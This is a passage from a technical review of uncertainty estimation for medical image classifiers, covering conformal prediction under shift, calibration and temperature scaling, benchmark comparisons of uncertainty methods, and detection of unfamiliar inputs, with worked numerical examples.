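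Weighting the calibration scores can correct for a shift in the mix of patients. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its calibration set is half infants and half adults, while its real patients are 5% infants and 95% adults. Each infant's score should get a weight of 5/50 = 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 95/50 = 1.9. The developer must know these ratios, which is easy for age groups but hard for photographs from a new camera. The method also assumes the relationship between scans and diagnoses has stayed the same.

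If the population drifts over time in an unknown way, developers can give recent cases more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) is the source of a bound for this approach:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢ εᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i, scaled so that the weights of all calibration cases and the new case add to 1. The distance εᵢ measures how far the distribution behind case i differs from today's, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With 99 equally weighted cases, each at a distance of 0.02, the loss is at most about 4 percentage points, which leaves 86%. Nobody knows the distances in practice, so a developer has to guess how fast the population is changing. Discarding old cases also leaves fewer scores to calibrate with, which makes coverage more variable.

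Online methods adjust the threshold as results come in, raising it after a set misses the true answer and lowering it slightly after a success. They don't need a description of the shift, but they need the true answers soon after the predictions. A weather service gets these the next day, while a skin clinic may wait weeks for a biopsy and never learn the answer for lesions that nobody removed. The coverage is also a long-run average, so long lists this month can offset last month's missed diagnoses in that average.

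None of these repairs helps with the photograph of a bedsheet, which has no correct diagnosis. A variant of conformal prediction can flag unfamiliar inputs by comparing each input's unfamiliarity score with the scores of ordinary cases. Its guarantee limits false alarms, for example to 10% of ordinary photographs, but sets no minimum for the share of bedsheet photographs it will catch.

### Choosing within a set

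A doctor who reads "melanoma or mole" still has to decide what to do. Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set leaves this decision open because it doesn't show which of its labels are more credible. They contrast it with a calibrated forecast. Someone who knows nothing beyond that forecast gets the best average result by treating its probabilities as true.

With a set, reasonable people can reach different conclusions. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a person starts with beliefs of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in answers A, B and C, and then sees a set containing B and C, with 95% coverage:

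| How the person uses the set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Gives the set 95% and divides that according to earlier beliefs | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treats the listed answers as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who had recorded how often each answer was right for each prediction set could do better than any of these, but few doctors will have such a record. A person who knew exactly how photographs relate to diagnoses would learn nothing from the set. Sets can therefore help only people with incomplete knowledge or limited time, for instance by cutting a thousand possible labels to a few worth checking.

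How much prediction sets help depends on the person's skill. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of decision-maker, an expert who verifies the labels in the set and one who picks a label from it at random. If the expert always recognises the true label when it is in the set, a larger set does no harm and the expert's accuracy equals the coverage. The random guesser, given two labels each time, would be right half as often as the expert.

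Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, do give a rule for choosing an action, but for a person with a different goal, who wants a result at least as good as a stated level in, say, 90% of cases, and wants that level to be as high as possible on average. Financial analysts call this level "value at risk". Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the person knows only the set and its average coverage, the best protection against an unfavourable distribution is the worst-case rule of choosing the action whose worst result over the labels in the set is best.

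They tested the idea on chest X-rays with a table of how good each action is for each condition. Two of its four rows are:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

If the set is "normal or COVID-19", the worst results of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the worst-case rule selects more tests. A person who maximises the average result would take no action unless the probability of COVID-19 exceeded 43%. In the experiment, which involved no doctors, acting on calibrated probabilities gave the best average result but left over 60% of COVID-19 cases without action. Using the worst-case rule with sets designed for it and 98% coverage cut that share to below 10% and lowered the average result by less than 5%.

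Part of this difference comes from the table, which makes a missed case of COVID-19 only slightly worse than an unnecessary test. If a missed case scored −50 instead of 0, a person maximising the average score would order tests once the probability passed about 9%. People who fear rare disasters can therefore give them lower scores and keep using probabilities. The case for sets is stronger when the probabilities of rare events are unreliable. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* warns that acting on an unreliable forecast can lead to catastrophic errors, whereas average coverage doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

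Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, for the value-at-risk goal, applying the worst-case rule to a well-designed set works as well as any decision made with knowledge of the full distribution. This is the strongest argument for sets, but the best design depends on the values in the table. Two patients who weigh surgery differently might need different sets from the same photograph, and a standard set built only from the classifier's probabilities may not be the best for either of them.

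The worst-case rule also ignores every label outside the set. If the clinic's classifier gave 0.75 to a mole, 0.15 to a keratosis and 0.10 to melanoma, the 28% cut-off would leave only the mole, and the rule would treat the lesion as harmless. Value at risk puts no limit on how bad the excluded cases can be. In treatment decisions, the outcome also depends on the action, so *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives each action its own set of likely outcomes and examines what guarantee would then justify the worst-case rule.

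Hullman and colleagues accept the result and agree that such caution may suit some medical decisions. They disagree with the broader idea that coverage alone makes a prediction set useful, because people have different goals and may not follow the rule.

### When the doctor has extra information

Doctors often know things that the model doesn't, such as how fast a lesion has grown. Suppose that the patient with the clinic's set of "melanoma or mole" describes a history that is four times as common with a keratosis as with either of the other two. If the history is unrelated to what the photograph shows once the diagnosis is known, the doctor can multiply the keratosis probability by four and rescale:

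| | Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| With the patient's history | 39% | 22% | 39% |

The keratosis is now about as likely as melanoma, even though the prediction set left it out. A doctor who saw only the set couldn't make this correction, because the set doesn't show whether an omitted diagnosis had a probability of 14% or 0.1%.

Following probabilities blindly is also risky. Hullman and colleagues point out that a forecast calibrated on photographs may not be calibrated among patients with a particular history, so a doctor who trusts it over better private information can make a worse decision. A prediction set's coverage can fail among such patients too. Hullman and colleagues' ideal is a forecast that remains calibrated given both the model's prediction and the doctor's own, which requires records of doctors' judgements as well as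 outcomes.

Calibrated probabilities also require more data than prediction sets. According to Hullman and colleagues, the number of cases needed to calibrate the probabilities of all labels together grows exponentially with the number of labels, while 99 cases are enough for a set with 90% average coverage. A display could combine the two by marking the set within a full list of probabilities. The doctor would then see the 14% for the keratosis, but the coverage guarantee would apply to the set, not to the individual percentages.

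## Benchmark tests of uncertainty estimates from neural networks

Confidence scores and prediction sets are only as useful as the uncertainty estimates behind them. Researchers test these estimates with benchmarks, which run many methods on the same data. The simplest method is an ordinary neural network with no special treatment of uncertainty.

### Why softmax probabilities can mislead

The softmax function turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Suppose a skin classifier gives a photograph a score of 2 for melanoma, 1 for a mole and 0 for a keratosis. Softmax turns these scores into 67%, 24% and 9%. If every score were twice as large, melanoma would get 87%, but the predicted label and the network's accuracy would stay the same. The percentages therefore depend on the scale of the scores, which accuracy does not determine.

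Training tends to inflate the network's scores. Developers adjust the network to give the correct labels of the training photographs the highest possible probability. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, larger scores raise those probabilities further. The network still misclassifies some new photographs, and the larger scores give those wrong labels high probabilities too.

### Calibration error and temperature scaling

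The usual measure of the problem is expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. Here is an example with 100 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
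| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 50–70% | 20 | 55% | 65% | 10 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.5 percentage points, usually written 0.075. If we merge the lower two bins, their average confidence is 70% and their accuracy 68%, and the calibration error falls to 0.035. The predictions haven't changed, but overconfidence in one group now partly cancels underconfidence in the other. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that the choice of bins can affect the calibration error and that small test sets make it less reliable. They therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, which needs no bins and also reflects accuracy.

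Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every raw score by one number, T, before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that maximizes the probability of the correct labels on held-out cases. In the example above, T = 2 would bring the inflated 87% back to 67%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same.

Early studies found that neural networks were overconfident, but some newer networks are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, classified 86.2% of the test photographs correctly but had a calibration error of 0.094, mainly because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016.

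Temperature scaling makes a network's confidence percentages more accurate, but it does little to help a doctor choose which predictions to check. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared eighteen methods on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the calibration error, but it was no better than the uncorrected network at giving wrong predictions more uncertainty than correct ones.

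### How the main methods work

When the prediction is a number, such as days in hospital, the network can have a second output for the variance of its error. If μ is the predicted number, σ² the predicted variance and y the true outcome, training minimises

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term reduces the penalty for an error when the predicted variance is large, and the second adds a penalty that grows with the variance. For an error of 4 days, the total is 8.0 if σ is 1 day, 1.9 if σ is 4 and 2.4 if σ is 10. The total is therefore lowest when σ matches the network's typical error on similar cases. This learned noise variance takes almost no computation, and developers use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to randomness. But the network learns it from the training data like any other output, so it can be wrong for an unfamiliar patient. *Measuring Orthogonality as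 the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for classifiers that predicts a variance for the raw scores, draws random scores from the resulting bell curves and averages the softmax results.

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. Developers train only one network but run it many times on each new case, 50 times in the tests by de Jong and colleagues. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals from optical sensors, combines the method with learned variances. Each run then serves as one candidate model in the variance formula given earlier, so disagreement between runs counts as epistemic uncertainty. A weakness is that this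 disagreement also depends on how much of the network the developer chooses to switch off. De Jong and colleagues found that this choice substantially affected the quality of the epistemic estimate.

A deep ensemble replaces the repeated runs with separately trained networks. Ten networks take ten times as much computation to train and run. A shallow ensemble needs less because it duplicates only the final part of the network and shares the rest. Averaging the networks' predictions usually makes them more accurate too, so an ensemble can score better on a test without having a better uncertainty estimate.

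The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how steeply the training loss rises as the network's numerical settings, called weights, move away from their trained values. The steeper the rise, the narrower the range of values that fit the data well. For a single weight, the method draws a bell curve around the trained value, with a variance of 1 divided by the curvature of the loss. Developers can then sample many slightly different networks from these curves and compare their predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They often apply the method only to the last layer, which reduces the computation and requires no retraining. However, the method covers only networks close to the original, and a very different network might fit the data just as well.

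Evidential networks are meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in one run. The network outputs a number for each label that works like a count of past cases, rather than a single probability. Equal counts for melanoma and a mole give each an estimated probability of 50%, but counts of 1 and 1 stand for no evidence, while counts of 50 and 50 stand for strong evidence that the probability is close to 50%.

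Distance-aware networks estimate epistemic uncertainty from how far a new case lies from the training data. An ordinary network can turn two very different photographs into nearly identical internal representations, so later layers cannot distinguish the unusual one from the familiar one. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) restricts each layer to better preserve differences between inputs. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. SNGP needs only one network, but developers must apply the restriction during training.

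### Choosing which predictions to check

Mucsányi and colleagues started every method from the same pretrained network and measured the chance that it assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong prediction than to a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Most methods scored within 0.014 of the ordinary network.

Results were similar two years later. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, withheld a growing share of the most uncertain ImageNet predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. The ordinary network was highly competitive. Some methods did beat it, which Hofman and colleagues attribute mainly to how those methods built their ensembles. A developer who only wants to send the most doubtful cases to a doctor therefore gains little from a computationally demanding method, at least on ordinary photographs. Ensembles had a clearer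 advantage on pictures very unlike the training data.

### Calibration after the data change

A percentage that was accurate during testing can become wrong when the data change. Roschewitz and colleagues cite Ovadia and colleagues (2019) as an early source on this problem. Much of the later research used artificially blurred or distorted photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues instead trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic changes, including mammograms from a different scanner, chest X-rays from other scanners and patient populations, and tissue slides with different stains.

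Networks that started from foundation models (large models pretrained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated on the changed data than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than their members. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower calibration error on changed data, but applying it after averaging often worked better on familiar data.

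For single networks, adding pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary cases, improved calibration on changed data, even for medical images that look nothing like textures. On several datasets, however, it made calibration on familiar data worse. The extra pictures probably lower confidence in general, which helps when a network is overconfident and hurts when it isn't. For ensembles, they often made calibration worse on both kinds of data.

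Without such help, temperature scaling can't correct for a change that is absent from the calibration data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images and fitted the temperature on cloud-free images. Under cloud, one model had a calibration error of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after, so confidence and accuracy still differed by about 40 percentage points. Ensembles helped somewhat. A last layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, while accuracy stayed similar.

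Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling can make calibration worse. They distorted the ImageNet photographs in 19 ways at five levels of severity. The older networks became steadily worse calibrated as severity increased, but the newer ones became better calibrated. For example, suppose a network is right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. On blurred photographs, its accuracy falls to 70% and its confidence only to 68%, so the two nearly match. If the developer had first used temperature scaling to raise its confidence to 85% on clear photographs, it might report 77% on the blurred ones and be overconfident. This happened to EVA, another of the newer networks. At the highest severity, its calibration error was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

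Results from everyday photographs may not carry over to medicine. On four collections of biomedical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, an older design, were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of model generation. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, the ranking of methods changed substantially on nine of thirteen tasks.

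The two collections also differed in how well uncertainty estimates ranked cases from least to most doubtful once images were distorted. On ImageNet, the estimates separated right from wrong predictions almost as well as before, even when distortion had cut accuracy to below 25%. On CIFAR-10, they became worse at this as accuracy fell. The ranking can therefore remain useful when the percentages are wrong, but a clinic would have to check this on its own images.

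### Whether the two estimates measure different things

The high correlations between aleatoric and epistemic estimates mentioned earlier come from the same benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two estimates put all cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the twelve methods whose uncertainty can be split by entropy, the correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The same problem occurs in applied work, where the correlation reached 0.91 in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025).

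De Jong and colleagues object that correlation is the wrong test. If ambiguous photographs also tend to be rare in the training data, both kinds of uncertainty are high for the same photographs, and good estimates should be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues had already considered this and estimated that ImageNet itself could explain a correlation of at most 0.45, but the figure depends on the data. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about fifty people had labelled each picture. They took the spread of the labels as the true probabilities, and defined epistemic uncertainty as the extra error a network makes compared with someone who knows those probabilities. The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had a correlation of 0.87, so much of the correlation between the estimates on CIFAR-10 may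 be genuine.

De Jong and colleagues proposed a test that changes one source of uncertainty at a time. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate, and shuffled a growing share of the labels, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed. It responded to the amount of data, and its correlation with the effect of shuffled labels was only 0.015. The aleatoric estimate failed because its correlation with the effect of the amount of data was 0.947.

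The result was much worse for networks that started from pretrained weights, as many do in practice. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and treated them as an ensemble. The epistemic estimates were tiny and correlated at 0.985 with the effect of shuffled labels. Networks that start from the same weights probably end up too similar for their predictions to differ much. Larger networks may make the problem worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work in which epistemic estimates vanished as networks grew. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model may therefore improve calibration but remove the differences between predictions that were supposed to reveal gaps in the model's knowledge.

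*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The test paired the inputs of 13 real datasets with new outcomes generated from known rules and known noise, so that the true uncertainty of each case could be calculated. It compared 17 methods on 312 such tasks, all of which involved predicting numbers. Rank correlations between the estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. A version of SNGP was one of the two best methods.

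Wizgall and colleagues also found that the two estimates were less mixed than earlier work had suggested. With a standard ensemble, they were slightly less correlated than the true noise and the true spread of the rules consistent with the data. But every method tracked this spread better than it tracked the expected error of its own predictions, because the spread leaves out bias. This supports the earlier advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

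The restriction that preserves differences between inputs seems to be part of why SNGP did well. Its epistemic estimate correlated at 0.65 with the true value, against 0.38 for a related method without the restriction. Adding the restriction to four other methods that rely on a single network's internal description raised their correlations by about 0.10, but it made no difference to the epistemic estimates of ensembles or dropout. These results are for tabular data, and distance awareness did not always help with photographs. In the ImageNet test by Mucsányi and colleagues, another distance-aware method came last at recognising distorted pictures.

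Even when a method's two uncertainty estimates are partly distinct, using both may improve decisions only slightly. Paplhám and colleagues looked for cases where a system must limit both its total error and its avoidable error, because separate estimates should help most there. On the two datasets where the true quantities clearly differed, the best combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to ideal decisions than its best single estimate. Choosing which cases to label next is one of the main intended uses of the epistemic estimate, but Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty worked at least as well.

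One option is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks in which one part learns to predict avoidable errors and another lasting ambiguity, such as disagreement between the people who labelled the data. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making predictions worse. For medical images, several doctors would have to label the same training cases, which is expensive. The existing methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested on ImageNet leave room for improvement, as their estimates mostly had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement.

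### The case against evidential networks

Evidential networks learn from ordinary labels, which don't specify how much evidence each prediction should have. Hüllermeier describes a proof by Bengs and colleagues (2022) that the networks can't learn this with the usual training method.

During training, the network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, and its penalty is averaged over that distribution. Suppose it has seen three photographs of the same kind, and two were melanomas. The single probability with the lowest penalty is 2/3. Any spread around 2/3 includes values with higher penalties, which raises the average, so the network does best with no spread. The same is true after 2,000 melanomas in 3,000 photographs. The network should be far less certain of the probability after three photographs than after 3,000, but training rewards complete certainty in both cases.

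Developers often add a second penalty for moving too far from a state of no evidence. This preserves some spread, but the amount depends on the weight the developer gives the penalty. If the share of melanomas is the same, the best spread is still the same after three photographs as after 3,000. Bengs and colleagues proved that the problem is general and not specific to the family of distributions that evidential networks use.

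Both theory and experiments support the criticism of evidential methods. The best counterargument from the benchmarks is that an estimate can be useful without measuring ignorance. In the ImageNet test by Mucsányi and colleagues, two evidential methods were considerably better than the others at assigning more uncertainty to their own errors. But they were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers compared methods at similar accuracy. One of the two, the posterior network, is designed to address the criticism by basing its counts on how densely the training examples lie around a new case. Yet Hofman and colleagues found that both methods were worse than an ordinary network at choosing which predictions to withhold, and among the worst at recognising unfamiliar pictures. An evidential method was also one of the two worst in the tests by Wizgall and colleagues.

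### What a developer can display

These results justify some displays and not others:

| Method | A display the tests can justify | A claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with temperature scaling | A percentage, checked on recent cases from the same clinic | That the percentage still holds after a change of camera or patients |
| Learned noise variance | A range around a predicted number, if held-out cases confirm its coverage | That nothing could narrow the range |
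| Monte Carlo dropout | The average prediction, with a request to check cases where the runs disagree strongly | That the amount of disagreement is a probability of error |
| Deep ensemble | The average percentage after calibration, with the same request | That agreement shows the prediction is right |
| Laplace approximation | The average percentage after calibration | That a narrow spread rules out a different answer |
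| Evidential network | The average percentage, if it passes the same checks as an ordinary network's | That the counts show how much the network knows |
| Distance-aware network | A note that the case looks unlike the training data, after tests on the unfamiliar inputs the clinic expects | That a case without the note is familiar |

None of the methods yet justifies a general display that labels one case "ambiguous" and another "unfamiliar". A wrong label could lead a doctor to take the wrong next step. De Jong and colleagues conclude that separate estimates are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" and need thorough testing in each high-stakes setting. Until developers have done that testing, a single calibrated percentage is easier to defend.

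## Benchmark tests of detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Even a calibrated percentage is no use for the bedsheet or for a skin disease missing from the training set, because the classifier can't give the right answer. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input an unfamiliarity score and flags those that score above a threshold.

### Which inputs need a flag

A disease absent from the training data is a new class. The classifier is bound to get it wrong, so a doctor needs a warning every time such a disease appears. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) treats these cases as high-risk because missing one could lead to a misdiagnosis.

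Irrelevant or badly corrupted inputs also need a flag, but the doctor can respond by simply taking another picture. Anyone who looks at a photograph of a bedsheet will usually notice the mistake, so this flag is most useful where people don't look at every image.

Changed conditions, such as another scanner or hospital, are harder to judge because the listed diagnoses still apply and the classifier may still be right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. A detector that flagged every brightened image would mostly interrupt correct predictions at the mildest step but mostly catch errors at the strongest.

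Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with such images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count a blurry photo of a dog as familiar, because a person would still call it a dog. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to pick out changed conditions, since medical training data are often too scarce to train a classifier that copes with them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, would often rather have a classifier that works on images from other hospitals than a detector that merely flags them.

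When a clinic gets a new scanner, what its doctors need depends on how far the AI's accuracy falls, which the clinic can measure on labelled cases from that scanner. The scanner affects every image it produces, so one warning about it would probably be more useful than a separate flag on each image.

### How detectors score an input

The simplest detector uses the confidence score, which researchers in this field call the maximum softmax probability. If pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, the unfamiliarity score is

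1 − maxₖ pₖ

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between a network's raw scores, not on their overall level. The energy score keeps that level. If zₖ is the raw score of class k, the energy is

E = −ln Σ exp(zₖ)

and a higher energy means a less familiar input. Suppose one photograph gets raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three diagnoses, and another gets −3, −4 and −5. The largest probability is 67% for both. The energy is −2.4 for the first photograph and 2.6 for the second, which matches none of the three diagnoses well.

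Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the raw scores. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features φ with the average features μ of each class:

min over classes of (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by it makes a deviation count for more in a feature that varies little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input that is 5 units from the nearest class average on each feature has a score of 25 + 0.25. Nearly all of its distance comes from the feature with the smaller standard deviation.

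Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance from an input's features to those of a nearby training example, such as the 50th closest. They don't assume that each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution, but they must store the features of the training examples, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a privacy risk. Both distances work only if the features preserve the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which the distance-aware networks described earlier are designed to ensure.

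### Foreign images with a high likelihood

A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves, p(x), instead of the probability of each label. It seems well suited to detecting unfamiliar images, since a developer could train it on familiar ones and flag any new image to which the model assigns a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a generative model with likelihoods that can be computed exactly. They trained it on images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

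| Images given to the model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training pictures | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |

Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. With a gap of about 1.07 bits per dimension, a typical house number gets a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test picture. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would therefore flag the familiar pictures first. Two other types of generative model did the same, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than house numbers.

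Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the variance of the images. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the values vary less in the house numbers. A bell curve is highest at its centre, so data packed more tightly around the same centre get a higher density than the data used to fit the curve. Their derivation covers only a simplified version of Glow, but a further test supports the explanation. Making pictures greyer, which moves pixel values towards the middle, raised their likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. The researchers also suggest that the models learned low-level pixel statistics more than the content of the pictures.

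An input can have a high density without being typical. If we draw 3,072 independent values from a standard bell curve, the point with the highest density has every value at zero. But almost every draw lies about 55 units from that point (the square root of 3,072), because there is far more volume at that distance than close to the point. A detector could flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. However, Li and colleagues warn that typicality can be defined in several ways, that these definitions can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

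They also see a more basic problem. The density of an input under the familiar data is not the probability that the input is foreign. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar curve, but 2 is about 7 times as likely under the foreign curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar one. Even a perfect model of the familiar data can't separate these two values without some knowledge of the foreign data.

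### Two measures of detection

Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

A clinic has to choose one threshold, so it also needs to know the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, often written FPR@95. This is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of OOD inputs. Some papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, use the same abbreviation for the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

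A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists an older detector, OpenMax, with an average AUROC of 89% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and a false-alarm rate of 34%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a clinic's system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is better than most detectors do on difficult inputs.

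| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. At OpenMax's false-alarm rate, there would be about 3,500 flags, with fewer than 3% correct. The false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1% for half of the flags to be correct.

The AUROC can't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. The benchmarks also contain a far larger share of OOD inputs than clinicians would expect. Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet classifiers on 45,000 familiar photographs, and one of their OOD collections alone has 49,000.

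Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on their consequences. A doctor can retake a photograph in seconds, but getting a second opinion takes much longer. People may also learn to ignore a flag that is usually wrong.

### Near and far inputs in the benchmarks

The first version of the standard benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated near-OOD inputs, which differ from the training data only in their class, from far-OOD inputs, which also differ obviously in style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, pictures of apples or bottles are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues extended the benchmark to about 40 methods and to ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues then built a medical counterpart from 14 datasets covering tissue slides, keyhole surgery and brain scans, and tested 24 methods on it. The table gives AUROC in per cent for near and far inputs, with the medical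 results averaged over the three fields.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far | Medical, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88 / 91 | 76 / 85 | 53 / 64 |
| Energy | 88 / 91 | 76 / 89 | 49 / 63 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84 / 90 | 55 / 74 | 79 / 81 |
| Nearest neighbour | 91 / 93 | 71 / 90 | 72 / 76 |

Near inputs were harder to detect in every column. On ImageNet, this is partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD collections into near and far by how hard they were to detect. ASH, which modifies the network's features, was the best ordinary add-on for ImageNet. It reached 96% on far inputs but 78% on near ones. Training the network on artificially varied photographs raised the score on near inputs to 82%.

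No detector was best on every benchmark. The Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing on near inputs for ImageNet, but it was the best of the four on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may produce more compact clusters of features. ImageNet results are therefore probably a poor basis for choosing a detector for a hospital.

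Confidence failed as a detector of unfamiliar medical images partly because classifiers can be more confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. One classifier, which recognised surgical instruments in gallbladder operations, predicted "grasper" with an average confidence of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments in pig kidney operations. The robotic instruments' features clustered near those of the grasper, so the classifier gave that label to instruments that didn't clearly belong to any class.

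Benchmark scores can overstate how well a detector works. The top medical detector had an average AUROC of 96% on near inputs. It combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, including early layers that respond to edges and colours. It distinguished unfamiliar tissue from familiar tissue almost perfectly when both the tumour type and the scanner had changed, but did much worse on a different human tumour photographed with the same scanner at the same institution. It had apparently responded more to the change of equipment than to the new disease. Its developers had also used OOD examples to set the layer weights, an advantage that a detector in a real clinic would not have. On near inputs for ImageNet, its AUROC was 50%, the same as guessing.

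Zhang and colleagues also tested changed conditions by adding distorted, restyled and newly collected photographs to the familiar set. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods, and from 76% to 61% for the confidence score. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fault because the detectors flag pictures of known classes. However, the classifier's accuracy was only 54% on the enlarged familiar set, compared with 76% on the original. Many of the unwanted flags may therefore have marked wrong predictions, which a person would want to check.

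### Newer benchmarks

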